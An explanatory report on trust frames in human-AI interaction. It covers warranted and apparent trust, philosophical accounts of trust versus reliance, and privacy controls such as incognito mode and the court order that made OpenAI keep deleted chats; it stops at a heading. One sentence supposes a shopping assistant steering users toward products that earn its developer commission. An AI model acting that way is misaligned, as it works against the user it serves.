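# Trust frames in human-AI interaction: when trust in a software system is real and when it is only apparent

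## What a trust frame is and what it means for one to be warranted

In human-AI interaction, a trust frame is the set of assumptions a user makes, and acts on without checking, about what an AI system is, what it does and what it will not do. For example, a user has had a worrying medical result and has told nobody at work. She describes her situation to a chatbot (a program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which answers in ordinary language) and asks whether she has to tell her manager. She gets a kind, well-organised reply and deletes the conversation.

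She has assumed, without noticing, that nobody else will read what she wrote. In the policies that *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined, OpenAI and Google both describe human review of chats and tell users to leave out personal information they would not want others to see. She has also assumed something about how long the company keeps her words, probably that it erases them when she presses delete. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reports that, as of September 2025, Anthropic's standard was to keep chats with its chatbot Claude for 30 days if the user had opted out of their use for training and for up to five years otherwise, while Google's default for Gemini was 18 months.

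A user who trusts a chatbot may assume that it is on her side. In *AI and Trust*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) argued that people will think of AIs as friends when they are services, and that the corporations controlling them will take advantage of the confusion. The user also assumes that the system has done what it appears to have done. Suppose she asks the chatbot to delete their conversation, and it replies that the conversation is gone. One woman interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) imagined deleting her chats this way, but said she would not have much confidence that it had worked. Fifteen of the participants expected the company to keep copies whatever they did.

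Doubts like hers make the definition harder to apply. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American users of ChatGPT. 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average the respondents doubted that their own would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 13% legal matters. We can't tell from the disclosures alone whether such people assume confidentiality or have given up on it. Some may lack a better option. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) studied people who turn to chatbots for mental health support. Participants who knew more about data practices did not reliably do more to protect themselves, and the settings that companies offered limited what anyone could do.

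A workable test of whether an assumption belongs to a user's trust frame is what she would have done had she known it was false. If she would have closed the window, the assumption is part of the frame, whatever she says in a survey. If she would have typed the same words knowing that a reviewer might read them, she knowingly took a risk, and confidentiality was never part of the frame. The 47% presumably include both kinds of users.

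The assumptions come partly from a picture of the system that leaves most of it out. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues had 21 people go through the steps of booking a New York hotel, once with Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service, and once with ChatGPT, which used the travel company Expedia. The participants then drew where their data went. They drew the ChatGPT arrangement more simply and more uniformly, and they trusted it more, even though it involved an additional company. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher trust to the simpler picture. Twenty-one interviews cannot establish that, but people probably do become more confident when they overlook places where their data might leak.

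*Stop Anthropomorphizing Software 3.0*, an essay on a personal website signed "Consentful Cybernetics", uses "trust frame" differently. It applies the term to the system's side of the exchange: a declared role, a defined scope, stated limits, a record open to audit, and a route for correction when something fails. Builders write this kind of frame, and users can inspect it. The frame defined above is instead in the user's head, is usually unwritten, and may not correspond to anything on the system's side.

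### Cues and guarantees

The woman at the chat window based her confidence on a kind reply, a private-looking window and a button labelled "delete". These are *cues*, features of an interface, such as tone, role name, icon or button label, from which users infer that an assumption is justified. The term comes from communication research. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) defines a trustworthiness cue as any information within a system that can contribute to a user's trust judgment. The definition is deliberately broad because people also rely on information that has no bearing on whether a system is trustworthy. In one survey of 2,500 web users cited in the paper, people judging a site's credibility mentioned the look of its design more often than any other feature.

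An irrelevant cue can raise people's trust in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants answers from language models (the trained networks that produce a chatbot's text), varied the length of the accompanying explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured that ability as the chance that a participant rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of the answer and the model's confidence, which is no real difference. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now several generations old, so the size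 of the effect may have changed.

Some cues do carry real information, though. In the same study, Steyvers and colleagues also looked at only the cases in which the wording ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to its answer. In those cases, people's judgments tracked the truth more closely. Liao and Sundar likewise require that a good cue reflect an actual property of the system, that its maker use it truthfully, and that it lead the intended users to well-calibrated judgments. A deceiver can display a padlock icon for free. Liao and Sundar also recommend "expensive" cues, such as a certificate from an outside reviewer or a long audit trail, which they reason are harder for a deceiver to produce.

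A *guarantee* is whatever makes an assumption true, apart from how the system looks or sounds. This report divides guarantees into four kinds, a working division that doesn't come from any published scheme.

- *Technical enforcement* is a guarantee by design: the builders have made a system that cannot do otherwise, within stated limits. A model that runs on a laptop with the network off cannot send the chat to anyone, though whoever picks up the laptop may still read it.
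- A *legal duty* is a guarantee by law: it binds an identifiable party, who has to answer for a failure. A clinic that passes a patient's diagnosis to her employer without permission can face a penalty.
- A *published promise* is a commitment in a company's terms, policy or behaviour document, which the company can usually change. Anthropic had a policy of not training on consumer chats without explicit consent; by September 2025 it trained on them unless the user opted out.
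- A *trained disposition* is a tendency that training gave a model, and it holds at some rate. A chatbot that keeps a password secret in 98 attempts out of 100, to invent a figure, gives it away in the other two.

All the cues that lead someone to trust a system can remain when the guarantee behind them is gone. A patient who describes a trauma to her therapist and then to a chatbot may get equally gentle answers from both. But according to *Engagement-Optimized Care*, HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, does not protect the chatbot conversation, courts can subpoena it, and terms of service allow the company to share it and train models on it.

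Only one of the four kinds, a trained disposition, lies in the model itself. The others lie in the hardware and software around it, in statutes, and in a company's commitments. This fits an argument in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) that people do not trust an AI system alone, but an arrangement of institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms that includes the system. This may overstate what users have in mind, since the woman at the window was hardly thinking about accountability mechanisms, but it is sound advice on where to look for a guarantee.

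### Contracts, and trust that depends on them

A guarantee may exist but have nothing to do with why a person feels confident. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to distinguish the guarantee from the person's reasons for confidence.

It begins with vulnerability. In a basic definition from sociology, A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and A accepts vulnerability to B's actions. Jacovi and colleagues carry this over to machines. For trust to exist, the user must see that some outcome would be bad for her and that it could really happen. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score is in this position, since a wrong score may mean a borrower who defaults. A person who asks a chatbot to name the capital of France, and already knows it, is not. It follows that an experiment which asks people whether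 they "trust" a model on a trivial task, with nothing at stake, does not measure trust at all. (Jacovi and colleagues keep the word *reliance* for tools to which nobody attributes intent, a line that philosophers dispute.)

Jacovi and colleagues argue that all human trust in AI is *contractual trust*, the belief that someone will stick to a particular commitment. They take the idea from the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant. A contract in this sense is any expectation about behaviour, even an unstated one, such as giving correct answers or keeping a secret. They quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who was positive that his word processor would handle a simple document and equally confident that it would crash on a long one, so he could not have given a single answer about whether he trusted it. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025)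 still defines trustworthiness as the capability to fulfil explicit, predefined commitments.

They conclude that anyone who wants to discuss whether a user is right to trust must first state the contract, which may be implicit in her mind. We can't answer "Does she trust the chatbot?" until we specify a contract, such as that nobody at her company will ever read this conversation. A trust frame, in these terms, is a bundle of unstated contracts, and examining it starts with writing them out one at a time.

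Let H be a person, M an AI model and C a contract. M is *trustworthy* to C if it is capable of maintaining C. H *trusts* M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions. H's trust is *warranted* if M's trustworthiness causes it, which means that an intervention to change M's capability to maintain C, possible at least in theory, would change H's trust. Otherwise, the trust is *unwarranted*.

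The test can be expressed as the difference t(1) − t(0), where t(1) is H's level of trust when M can keep the contract and t(0) is her level when M cannot, with everything else the same. This difference is the part of her trust that depends on whether M can keep the contract. If she is 90% confident in the first situation and 88% in the second, nearly all of her confidence comes from something else. Jacovi and colleagues propose a similar experimental protocol, in which researchers measure trust, handicap or improve the model, and measure trust again. They add that methods for doing this are underdeveloped.

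Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. Suppose a well-funded company produces both a handsome screen and an accurate model because it can afford both. A user who judges the model by the screen will then often be right. But if the engineers broke the model and left the screen alone, she would trust it just as much. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even while the model works. Jacovi and colleagues accept that a trustworthy model can receive unwarranted trust, and that in that case the trust is not betrayed.

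When the system runs in a distant data centre, almost no user would pass a strict reading of the test. If the operator quietly removed a safeguard tonight, even the most careful user's confidence would not fall tonight. What Jacovi and colleagues call trust by proxy offers a way out, in which an expert examines the system and others rely on the expert's opinion. A user who cannot inspect the data centre can still have confidence that depends on what is in it, provided that somebody does inspect it, would report a change, and would be heard. Even then, her confidence responds late. As Jacovi and colleagues point out, whether the expert deserves to be believed is a question about trust between people.

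Their definition also leaves out the cases that matter most for privacy, where someone trusts a model because they trust its developer. They class this as trust between people, and they consider the question of warrant ill-defined there, since a person may be able and willing to keep a commitment and still fail because she caught a cold. Applying the test to laws and company promises therefore extends their account. The extension seems reasonable because one can imagine changing a definite fact, such as whether a statute covers the conversation or whether a clause is in the terms, without having to consider anyone's character. However, a guarantee that depends on people to carry it out can still fail, just as an able and willing person can.

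### Right by luck

That leaves two questions about any assumption in a trust frame, whether it is true and whether the user's confidence depends on the guarantee. The answer to either one can be yes when the answer to the other is no. Every example in the table uses the same assumption, that no other person will read the chat.

| | The assumption is true | The assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Her confidence depends on the guarantee** | She runs the model on her own laptop and has switched the network off. If the connection came back, she would stop typing. | She chose a service whose terms forbid staff to read chats, and she would leave if the terms changed. An employee breaks the rule and reads hers. |
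| **Her confidence does not depend on the guarantee** | She goes by a padlock icon and a calm tone. Her employer's software contract happens to bar anyone from reading the chats, but she has never heard of it. | She goes by the same icon and the same tone, on a service whose reviewers read a sample of chats. |

In a *real trust relationship* (the upper row), a guarantee exists and the person's confidence would change if the guarantee went away. In an *apparent trust relationship* (the lower row), the confidence rests on cues that would be the same without a guarantee. Real trust does not ensure safety, since the user of the laptop and the user whom the employee betrayed both had real trust relationships, and one of them came to harm. The two users who relied on the padlock had the same reasons and the same feeling of privacy, but one of them was right only because of an agreement that neither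 had seen.

The rows also simplify real cases. Most people base their trust partly on a guarantee and partly on a tone of voice, so the subtraction above would give an intermediate figure for them.

On one common view, it doesn't matter if a user's trust is right only by luck. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* and found two rival definitions of warranted trust. One is the causal definition of Jacovi and colleagues. The other requires only that what the user thinks the system can do matches what it can do, and a lucky user meets this definition. In Mehrotra and colleagues' own view, trust can be appropriate without being warranted, as when a shopper trusts a website because of its polished design. The older terms overtrust, undertrust and calibrated trust, which *Addressing Trust in AI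 Systems through Education* (2026) still uses, also compare a level of confidence with a level of capability. By that measure, the employee with the padlock is calibrated on this assumption, because she has exactly as much confidence as the facts support.

Trust based on how a chat window looks can persist after the facts change. Suppose her employer switches to a cheaper supplier whose contract allows human review, and the new chat window also has a padlock. She will keep typing as before, while a colleague who had asked about the contract would at least have a reason to ask again. Published promises do change, as Anthropic's did in 2025, and a user who had relied on the look of the window would have had no reason to opt out.

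## Can a person trust software, or only rely on it?

Many philosophers would deny that the employee with the padlock, or her more careful colleague, trusts the chatbot. They hold that trust is something between people, and that we only *rely* on software, meaning that we act on the expectation that it will behave as predicted, without considering what it owes us. The disagreement is partly about a word, but it also affects whom we blame when a system fails and whether we think a user who feels betrayed by a chatbot has misunderstood what she was dealing with.

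*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the debate, describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". We rely on a bus because it is always on time. We rely on a doctor's competence too, but if we trust her, we also expect her to act in our interest. Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is, and therefore about whether a machine could have it.

### Goodwill, optimism and commitment

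The philosopher Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust, unlike mere reliance, requires relying on someone's goodwill. She describes a local shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. The customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and may count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They still rely on their neighbours' behaviour but no longer trust them, because a person who is afraid of a guard may still wish them harm.

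In Baier's best-known example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because he owed them nothing and his habits had nothing to do with them. Baier's first definition of trust follows from this contrast. To trust is to accept that another person could harm us through ill will or indifference, while not expecting them to.

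In Baier's analysis, A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B usually has some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, even if he meant well. A friend who hears someone's troubles should listen and keep them private, but not try to solve them uninvited. Baier thinks normal people pick up cues about where such limits lie. The woman who told a chatbot about her medical result gave it knowledge of her affairs, as she might have given a friend, but the limits on how that knowledge could be used were in a privacy policy. In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier says that a trusting person believes in the other party's competence as well as their goodwill.

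Karen Jones developed the idea of goodwill further. In her account, we trust someone when we are optimistic about her goodwill and expect that the thought that we are counting on her will move her to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jones as saying that this optimism limits the conclusions we draw about what the other person is likely to do. If a friend is late, someone who trusts her doesn't assume that she has no regard for his feelings.

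Katherine Hawley, from whom Jacovi and colleagues took part of their idea of contractual trust, held that trust does not require goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a worker who regularly brings too much lunch. A colleague who counts on the leftovers is only relying on him. If the worker had committed to sharing his lunch, the colleague could trust him to do so, whatever his motives. In Kelsall's summary of Hawley's account, X trusts Y to do something only if X believes that Y has a commitment to do it and relies on Y to keep that commitment. Kelsall rejects the reliance condition, arguing that we can trust people we never rely on, as long as we believe they would keep their commitments if we did.

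A chatbot would have to meet different conditions under each of these accounts. Under Baier's, it would have to be capable of wishing someone well, and under Jones's, it would also have to be moved by knowing that someone was depending on it. Hawley's account requires less of an inner life, but a chatbot would still have to be able to take on a commitment. It can produce the sentence "I will keep this between us", but it is less clear whether that sentence commits anyone to anything, since the chatbot does not control the company's logs and the company may have promised something different.

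### The case against trusting AI

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would agree that talk of trusting robots makes sense only if such trust shares important features with trust between people. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that trust in AI does not share them. The paper criticises a 2019 proposal by a group of experts advising the European Commission that AI technology itself should be trustworthy, along with the people and organisations around it.

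Ryan breaks trust between people into five components. The person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes it is competent, is vulnerable to what it does, may feel betrayed if it fails, and attributes a suitable motive to it, such as goodwill or a sense of obligation. A passenger in a self-driving car can meet the first three conditions. Ryan thinks she cannot meet the last two, because the car has no feelings towards her and nobody can hold it responsible. Some philosophers defend a thinner "rational" account, in which trusting another party only means predicting that it will do as expected. AI can satisfy that account, but Ryan replies that the account describes reliance rather than trust.

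Ryan also argues that when people speak of trusting AI, they divert responsibility from those who develop and use it. Durán and Pozzi report a more pointed version from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who expects malicious companies to try to escape liability by blaming the autonomy or consciousness of their own software. The word "trust" may affect behaviour less than Ryan and Bryson think. Drivers say they trust their brakes and still sue the manufacturer when the brakes fail. The danger is probably greater with a chatbot, because it can apologise for a mistake and we are used to apologies coming from whoever was at fault.

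In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary of his own journal article, Pepijn Al objects to the idea of trusting AI because software cannot respond to trust. Drawing on Jones, he points out that we depend on other people for most of what we want to do, which leaves us vulnerable. Trusting someone reduces that vulnerability because it tells her that we are counting on her, which gives her an extra reason to act. A trustworthy friend, for example, keeps a secret partly because we trusted her with it. But trusting a car does not make it less likely to break down, and trusting YouTube's algorithm does not improve its recommendations. Al concludes that we should trust the developers, and the people and institutions that use their systems, since they can respond to our trust and to our blame.

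His examples are a poor guide to chatbots, though, because a user can tell a chatbot, unlike a navigation system, that she is counting on it. If she types that her daughter is ill and that everything depends on a correct answer, the reply may well be more careful. The same words would have the same effect coming from someone who did not trust the chatbot and meant to check everything, but insincere words can also fool a friend. So the comparison with a car no longer settles whether software can respond to trust.

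Al's point about blame is more convincing. A user who scolds a chatbot may change how it responds for the rest of that conversation, but she will change how it answers other people only if her complaint reaches someone who can retrain or withdraw the chatbot.

Al also has to explain why we can trust institutions, and he answers that the people in them can respond to our trust. He accepts that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if it delivered perfect care. This is hard to believe, because a patient choosing between this hospital and one with devoted staff and a high infection rate should choose the first, and most people would say that she trusted it. Institutions might instead earn trust by following their rules and treating everyone alike. If so, a hospital can be trustworthy without responding to any particular patient's trust,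 and the lack of such a response in software is a weaker reason to think we cannot trust it than Al supposes.

### The case for trusting AI

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that one distinct form of trust does not require the trusted party to be an agent. To trust something in this sense is to stop asking whether it will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't think about whether it will hold, and someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the appointments it lists. Trusting the rope this way means being ready both to accept immediately that it will hold and to dismiss doubts about accepting it.

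Baier denies that Kant's neighbours trusted him, but on Nguyen's account they did if they had stopped wondering whether he would appear on time, even if he did not know they existed. Critics can reply that we also rely on many things without thinking about them. Ferrario and colleagues make a proposal similar to Nguyen's, that a doctor begins to trust a diagnostic system once she no longer feels any need to monitor it, and Durán and Pozzi object that they see no reason why mere reliance should require constant monitoring. Nor does checking always rule out trust, since a mother may trust a babysitter and still phone at nine. Nguyen can answer that he is describing only one form of trust. That seems right, but it means he and Baier disagree less than their verdicts on Kant suggest.

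Nguyen's account of trust is close to a trust frame, since a user can make unchecked assumptions about a rope or a chatbot without believing that either has goodwill. The Prindle Institute's introduction to an interview with Nguyen pointed out that nobody could get any work done if they had to reconsider Google Docs every time they opened it, but that using it without question leaves people vulnerable to large corporations.

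In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) rejects defining trust as reliance with something added. Working from Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, she describes a basic trust that comes before any justified belief. We have it in our senses and in the objects around us as well as in people. If she is right, Ryan was wrong to look for what must be added to reliance to make it trust. But a user can't rely on such a basic attitude to judge which chatbot deserves trust.

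Another defence revises Jones's definition of trustworthiness. On her later account, someone is trustworthy if she is competent and responds directly to the fact that another person is counting on her. The second requirement is there because people who are able to help may not bother. According to this defence, machines don't hold back effort in this way, so the requirement is unnecessary for them, and anyone who uses it to exclude them has assumed what she set out to prove. Without it, a trustworthy system is one that is reliably competent. It performs well under ordinary conditions and is *robust*, meaning that it continues to do so when conditions change.

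Accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose one chatbot answers 98% of questions about adult doses correctly and 80% of those about children's doses, while another answers 87% and 86% correctly. If half the questions concern children, the first chatbot is more accurate overall (89% against 86.5%), but the second is more robust because its accuracy hardly depends on the patient's age. A trustworthy system would have to be both accurate and robust, and a parent might reasonably reject both chatbots.

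The revision has two weaknesses. Jones's condition is not an arbitrary addition if, as Al argues, trust works by giving the other person a reason to act. And a definition based on competence does not settle who decides what the system should be competent at. Confidentiality can count as part of the job, as it does for a psychologist. But a company might also judge a chatbot by how long it keeps people talking, and a chatbot that is robust by that standard could be bad for its users under all conditions.

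Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, address this second weakness. They work at Google and Google DeepMind, which develop such assistants. They argue that users place trust in both the assistant and its developer, and that justifying this trust requires not only competence but also alignment between the interests, values and incentives of assistant, developer and user. For example, a shopping assistant might be excellent at finding products but still steer its user towards those that earn its developer a commission.

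They concede that it may be a category error to credit AI systems with motives and commitments, but argue that we can still trust a system in a derived sense, by trusting those who built or tested it. They also argue that many people experience their dealings with AI as trust while knowing it is not a moral agent. They add that "reliance" implies a law-like regularity that AI systems often lack, and that uncertainty is a mark of trust. This last argument is weak, because a farmer is uncertain about the weather and vulnerable to it but does not trust it. The case for two targets is much stronger and doesn't depend on that argument.

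Some defenders of trust in AI attribute a little agency to the software. Durán and Pozzi describe an argument by Starke and colleagues that begins with the Berlin key, which cannot be removed until the door is locked. If the key is an agent in a minimal sense because it helps to get doors locked, an AI system can be one too. That may be true, but we would not hold the key responsible for a burglary, and Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can support what we expect of those we trust.

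### A wrong dose

Suppose a father asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give his small daughter. In a friendly and confident reply, the chatbot gives twice the correct dose. He gives her that amount, and she spends two nights in hospital. The table applies each view to this case.

| View | Did he trust the chatbot? | Who or what let him down? |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill (Baier, Jones) | No. It had no goodwill towards him. | People at the company, if they were indifferent to the safety of users like him. |
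| Commitment (Hawley) | No, unless a chatbot can take on a commitment. | Whoever undertook that its answers would be fit to use, if anyone did. |
| Reliance only (Ryan, Al) | No. He relied on it. | Those who developed the chatbot or put it to use. |
| Unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | Yes, if he had stopped questioning its answers. | The chatbot. Who is to blame is a further question. |
| Reliable competence (Jones revised) | He could have. | The chatbot, if it often makes such errors or makes them once the patient is a child. |
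| Two targets (Manzini and colleagues) | Yes, and its developer too. | The assistant, the developer or both, depending on what went wrong. |

The answers depend heavily on what the company did. If its engineers knew that the chatbot confused adults' doses with children's, and its managers released it anyway to keep up with a rival, people at the company are at fault on nearly every view. If they had instead tested it carefully and published its error rate, Baier would find no ill will or indifference. The father might just have been unlucky, though the chatbot might still fail the test of reliable competence.

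If the chatbot gets all but one dosing question in ten thousand right, it still counts as reliably competent by that test, even after the daughter goes to hospital. Durán and Pozzi raise the same problem with a medical system that usually agrees with cancer specialists but tells one patient with a tumour that he is healthy. They ask whether doctors are still entitled to rely on it. The answer depends on how bad the rare failures are and whether anyone is likely to catch them, as well as on the success rate.

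On Hawley's account, we need to know what the company committed to. Its terms of service may say that the chatbot does not give medical advice. But the company chose to sell a product that readily answers questions about doses, so the father could argue that the company committed itself to answering them competently. Hawley's account does not specify whether the company's conduct or its terms should determine what it committed to.

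Hawley also doubted that we can trust groups at all. Her main reason, according to Bennett's reply, *Trusting groups* (2023), was that the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to them. If Hawley was right, Al's advice to trust the developers can only mean trusting individual engineers, whom the father will never meet. He can complain without settling this, because a company can owe someone compensation whether or not anyone can trust it.

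A company can foresee that parents will ask about medicines, even if it cannot foresee the particular wrong number its system will give. The objection that it could not have predicted this answer therefore has less force here than it would for a strange failure. Durán and Pozzi raise the difficulty of unpredictability for the philosopher Margit Sutrop, who holds that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions responsible for it. They note that many systems learn and adapt in ways that their makers cannot fully predict.

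### What does not depend on the word

On every view in the table, the father was vulnerable to a system that other people had made and offered to him. Those two facts are enough to raise most of the practical questions, such as what the makers knew, what they promised and what would have stopped the error from reaching a child. Manzini and colleagues describe a philosophical tradition with a separate word, *confidence*, for the attitude of people in his position. A patient who knows nothing of her doctor's motives can still have confidence in the hospital because of professional standards, certificates and laws. According to this tradition, we should look for assurances that reduce the need to trust when the other party may have conflicting interests.

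The test of warrant in Jacovi and colleagues also works with either "trust" or "reliance", since it doesn't require the system to have goodwill. Someone who agrees with Ryan can replace "trust" with "reliance" in the test, and the employee who went by the padlock will still fail it.

It is a mistake to treat feelings of betrayal as evidence that someone broke a commitment, because people have these feelings about machines as well as about friends. It is a more serious mistake to reason that, because software cannot betray anyone, nobody has let the user down. Ryan and Al want to direct attention to the people behind the software, which is why they deny that software can be trusted.

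They are also right that crediting a chatbot with goodwill can do harm. Manzini and colleagues note that human-like behaviour may even compensate for low reliability, so that people go on trusting a system that often fails. Jones's remark about optimism suggests how this could happen. A father who takes the friendly reply as a sign that the chatbot means well may assume it has a good reason for giving an oddly large number. If he had found the same number on an anonymous web page, he would have checked it against the bottle.

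## Privacy controls that do less than their names suggest: private browsing, delete, temporary chat and memory

The label on a control is a cue, like a friendly tone or a padlock. Someone who clicks "private", "delete" or "temporary" reasonably expects the software to do what the word ordinarily means, but it usually does something narrower. The makers often explain the difference on the same screen, so it matters whether people who read the explanation stop believing the label.

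### Private browsing

Every major web browser has a private mode, called Incognito in Google's Chrome, that discards a session's history, temporary files and cookies (small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser) when the user closes the session. The mode hides the session from other people who use the same computer, but not from the websites, the employer's network or the internet provider. Yet Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, once recommended incognito mode to anyone worried about tracking by federal and state authorities (Wu, Gupta and colleagues, 2018, *Your Secrets Are Safe*).

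Wu and colleagues tested whether browsers' own explanations correct such beliefs. They asked 460 Americans, recruited online, to imagine a new browser and showed each of them one of 13 versions of the page that opens with a private window. Twelve versions used the real wording of six browsers. The control version gave only vague assurances that the mode protected privacy and kept the user safe. Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations, such as whether an employer could track what someone did on its network.

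More than half of the participants (56.3%) thought Google would not save searches a user made in private mode while logged in to a Google account. Some thought websites could not estimate the user's location (40.2%), or that the user's employer (37.0%), the government (22.6%) or the internet provider (22.0%) could not track the user. Over a quarter expected private mode to give better protection against viruses.

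Most participants understood that private mode keeps a session out of the browser's history menu; only 5.2% were wrong about this. Participants' other mistakes came from extending that correct belief too far. Among those who were wrong about the Google searches, 144 reasoned that private mode doesn't save search history, confusing the record on Brian's computer with the record at Google.

The explanations barely helped. In 14 of the situations, the right answer did not depend on the browser or the context. People who had seen the vague control text got 10.4 of these right on average, compared with 11.1 for those who had seen Chrome's text and 11.3 for those who had seen the text from an older version of Chrome. No other text did significantly better than the control. People who had seen Opera's mobile text, under the heading "your secrets are safe", averaged 9.9, though that difference could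 be chance.

The experiment cannot show that the name caused the errors, because the researchers told everyone that the feature was called "private browsing mode". Four-fifths of the participants also used such a mode on their own desktop computers, at least occasionally, so their errors may have come from beliefs they already held. Testing the same feature under a plainer name, such as "no local history", would have helped to separate these explanations. The results still give companies reason not to rely on explaining the limits on screen, because these participants had instructions to read the text and a link to reopen it, which is more encouragement than most users get.

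People who use private browsing assume that nobody keeps a record of the session. The browser's software enforces part of this by discarding the local record. The guarantee covers only the device, so any website the browser contacts can still keep its own record.

Chrome's 2017 explanation of private browsing warned that activity might still be visible to websites, an employer or school, and the internet provider, but it didn't mention Google. In *Brown v. Google*, a class action filed in federal court in California in 2020, users complained that Google had collected data about their private sessions through the advertising and analytics tools it supplies to other websites. Google replied that they had consented. In August 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case for Google without a trial, because the company had never explicitly told users that it collected this data.

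The parties settled before trial. Under terms filed in April 2024, Google agreed to delete or de-identify billions of private browsing records, rewrite its disclosures, and block third-party cookies by default in Incognito for five years. The settlement gave users no money but left them free to sue individually for damages. Google kept the name Incognito. If Wu and colleagues are right that explanations change little, the rewritten disclosures probably did less for users than deleting the records.

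### Delete

A conversation with ChatGPT is on OpenAI's computers from the start, so a user who presses "delete" is asking the company to erase it. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the chat disappears from the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has to keep the chat for legal or security reasons. The user assumes the chat is already gone, but is relying on OpenAI's published promise to delete it later, subject to those exceptions.

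The legal exception took effect in May 2025. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In January they had complained that OpenAI was deleting such evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused at that point to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete and, if not, what the legal obstacle was.

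By May 2025, Judge Wang still had no satisfactory answer. On May 13, her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. The order applied even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI asked Judge Wang to reconsider her order, arguing that it already kept tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would add nothing. Her second order in the litigation (2025), dated 16 May, repeats a hypothetical she had put to the company in January, in which someone uses ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes his chats. If people like him delete more often than others, a sample of the surviving chats will understate the infringement. In June the district judge, Sidney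 Stein, left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright.

That inference is plausible and requires only a few guilty users. But the order also applied to everyone who had deleted a chat about a medical result or a marriage, and none of them were parties to the case.

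The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, as well as most developers who use OpenAI's models through its API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, as Judge Wang clarified at a hearing on 27 May, or the version for universities. It also did not affect developers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or the replies and so had nothing to preserve. Such an agreement gives stronger protection than a promise to delete, but weaker protection than hardware enforcement, because developers still depend on OpenAI to keep it.

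Judge Wang told the same hearing that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). The order lasted about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which she approved on 9 October, ended the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September.

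OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts connected with about 90 web domains that the newspapers had listed, most of them apparently news sites. In an update of 22 October, OpenAI said that the stored chats dated from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open them. The April date presumably reflects the 30-day delay, since a chat deleted in mid-April could still have been waiting for erasure when the order arrived.

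A user who relied on OpenAI's policy, and not just on the delete button, had a real trust relationship, because she would have changed her behaviour if the policy had changed. But OpenAI published its explanation on 5 June, more than three weeks after the court order, and by then a chat from May might already have been kept under the order. OpenAI did not break its promise to delete chats within 30 days, because the promise had always made an exception for legal requirements. It applies only if no court orders OpenAI to keep the chat during those 30 days.

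This condition may fail more often in future. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), Maatman, Donoho and Ryan of the law firm Duane Morris advise companies to design systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. A company that follows this advice will be able to comply with a narrower order than the one OpenAI received, but it will also have built a way to suspend deletions that its users request.

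### The order to hand over 20 million chats

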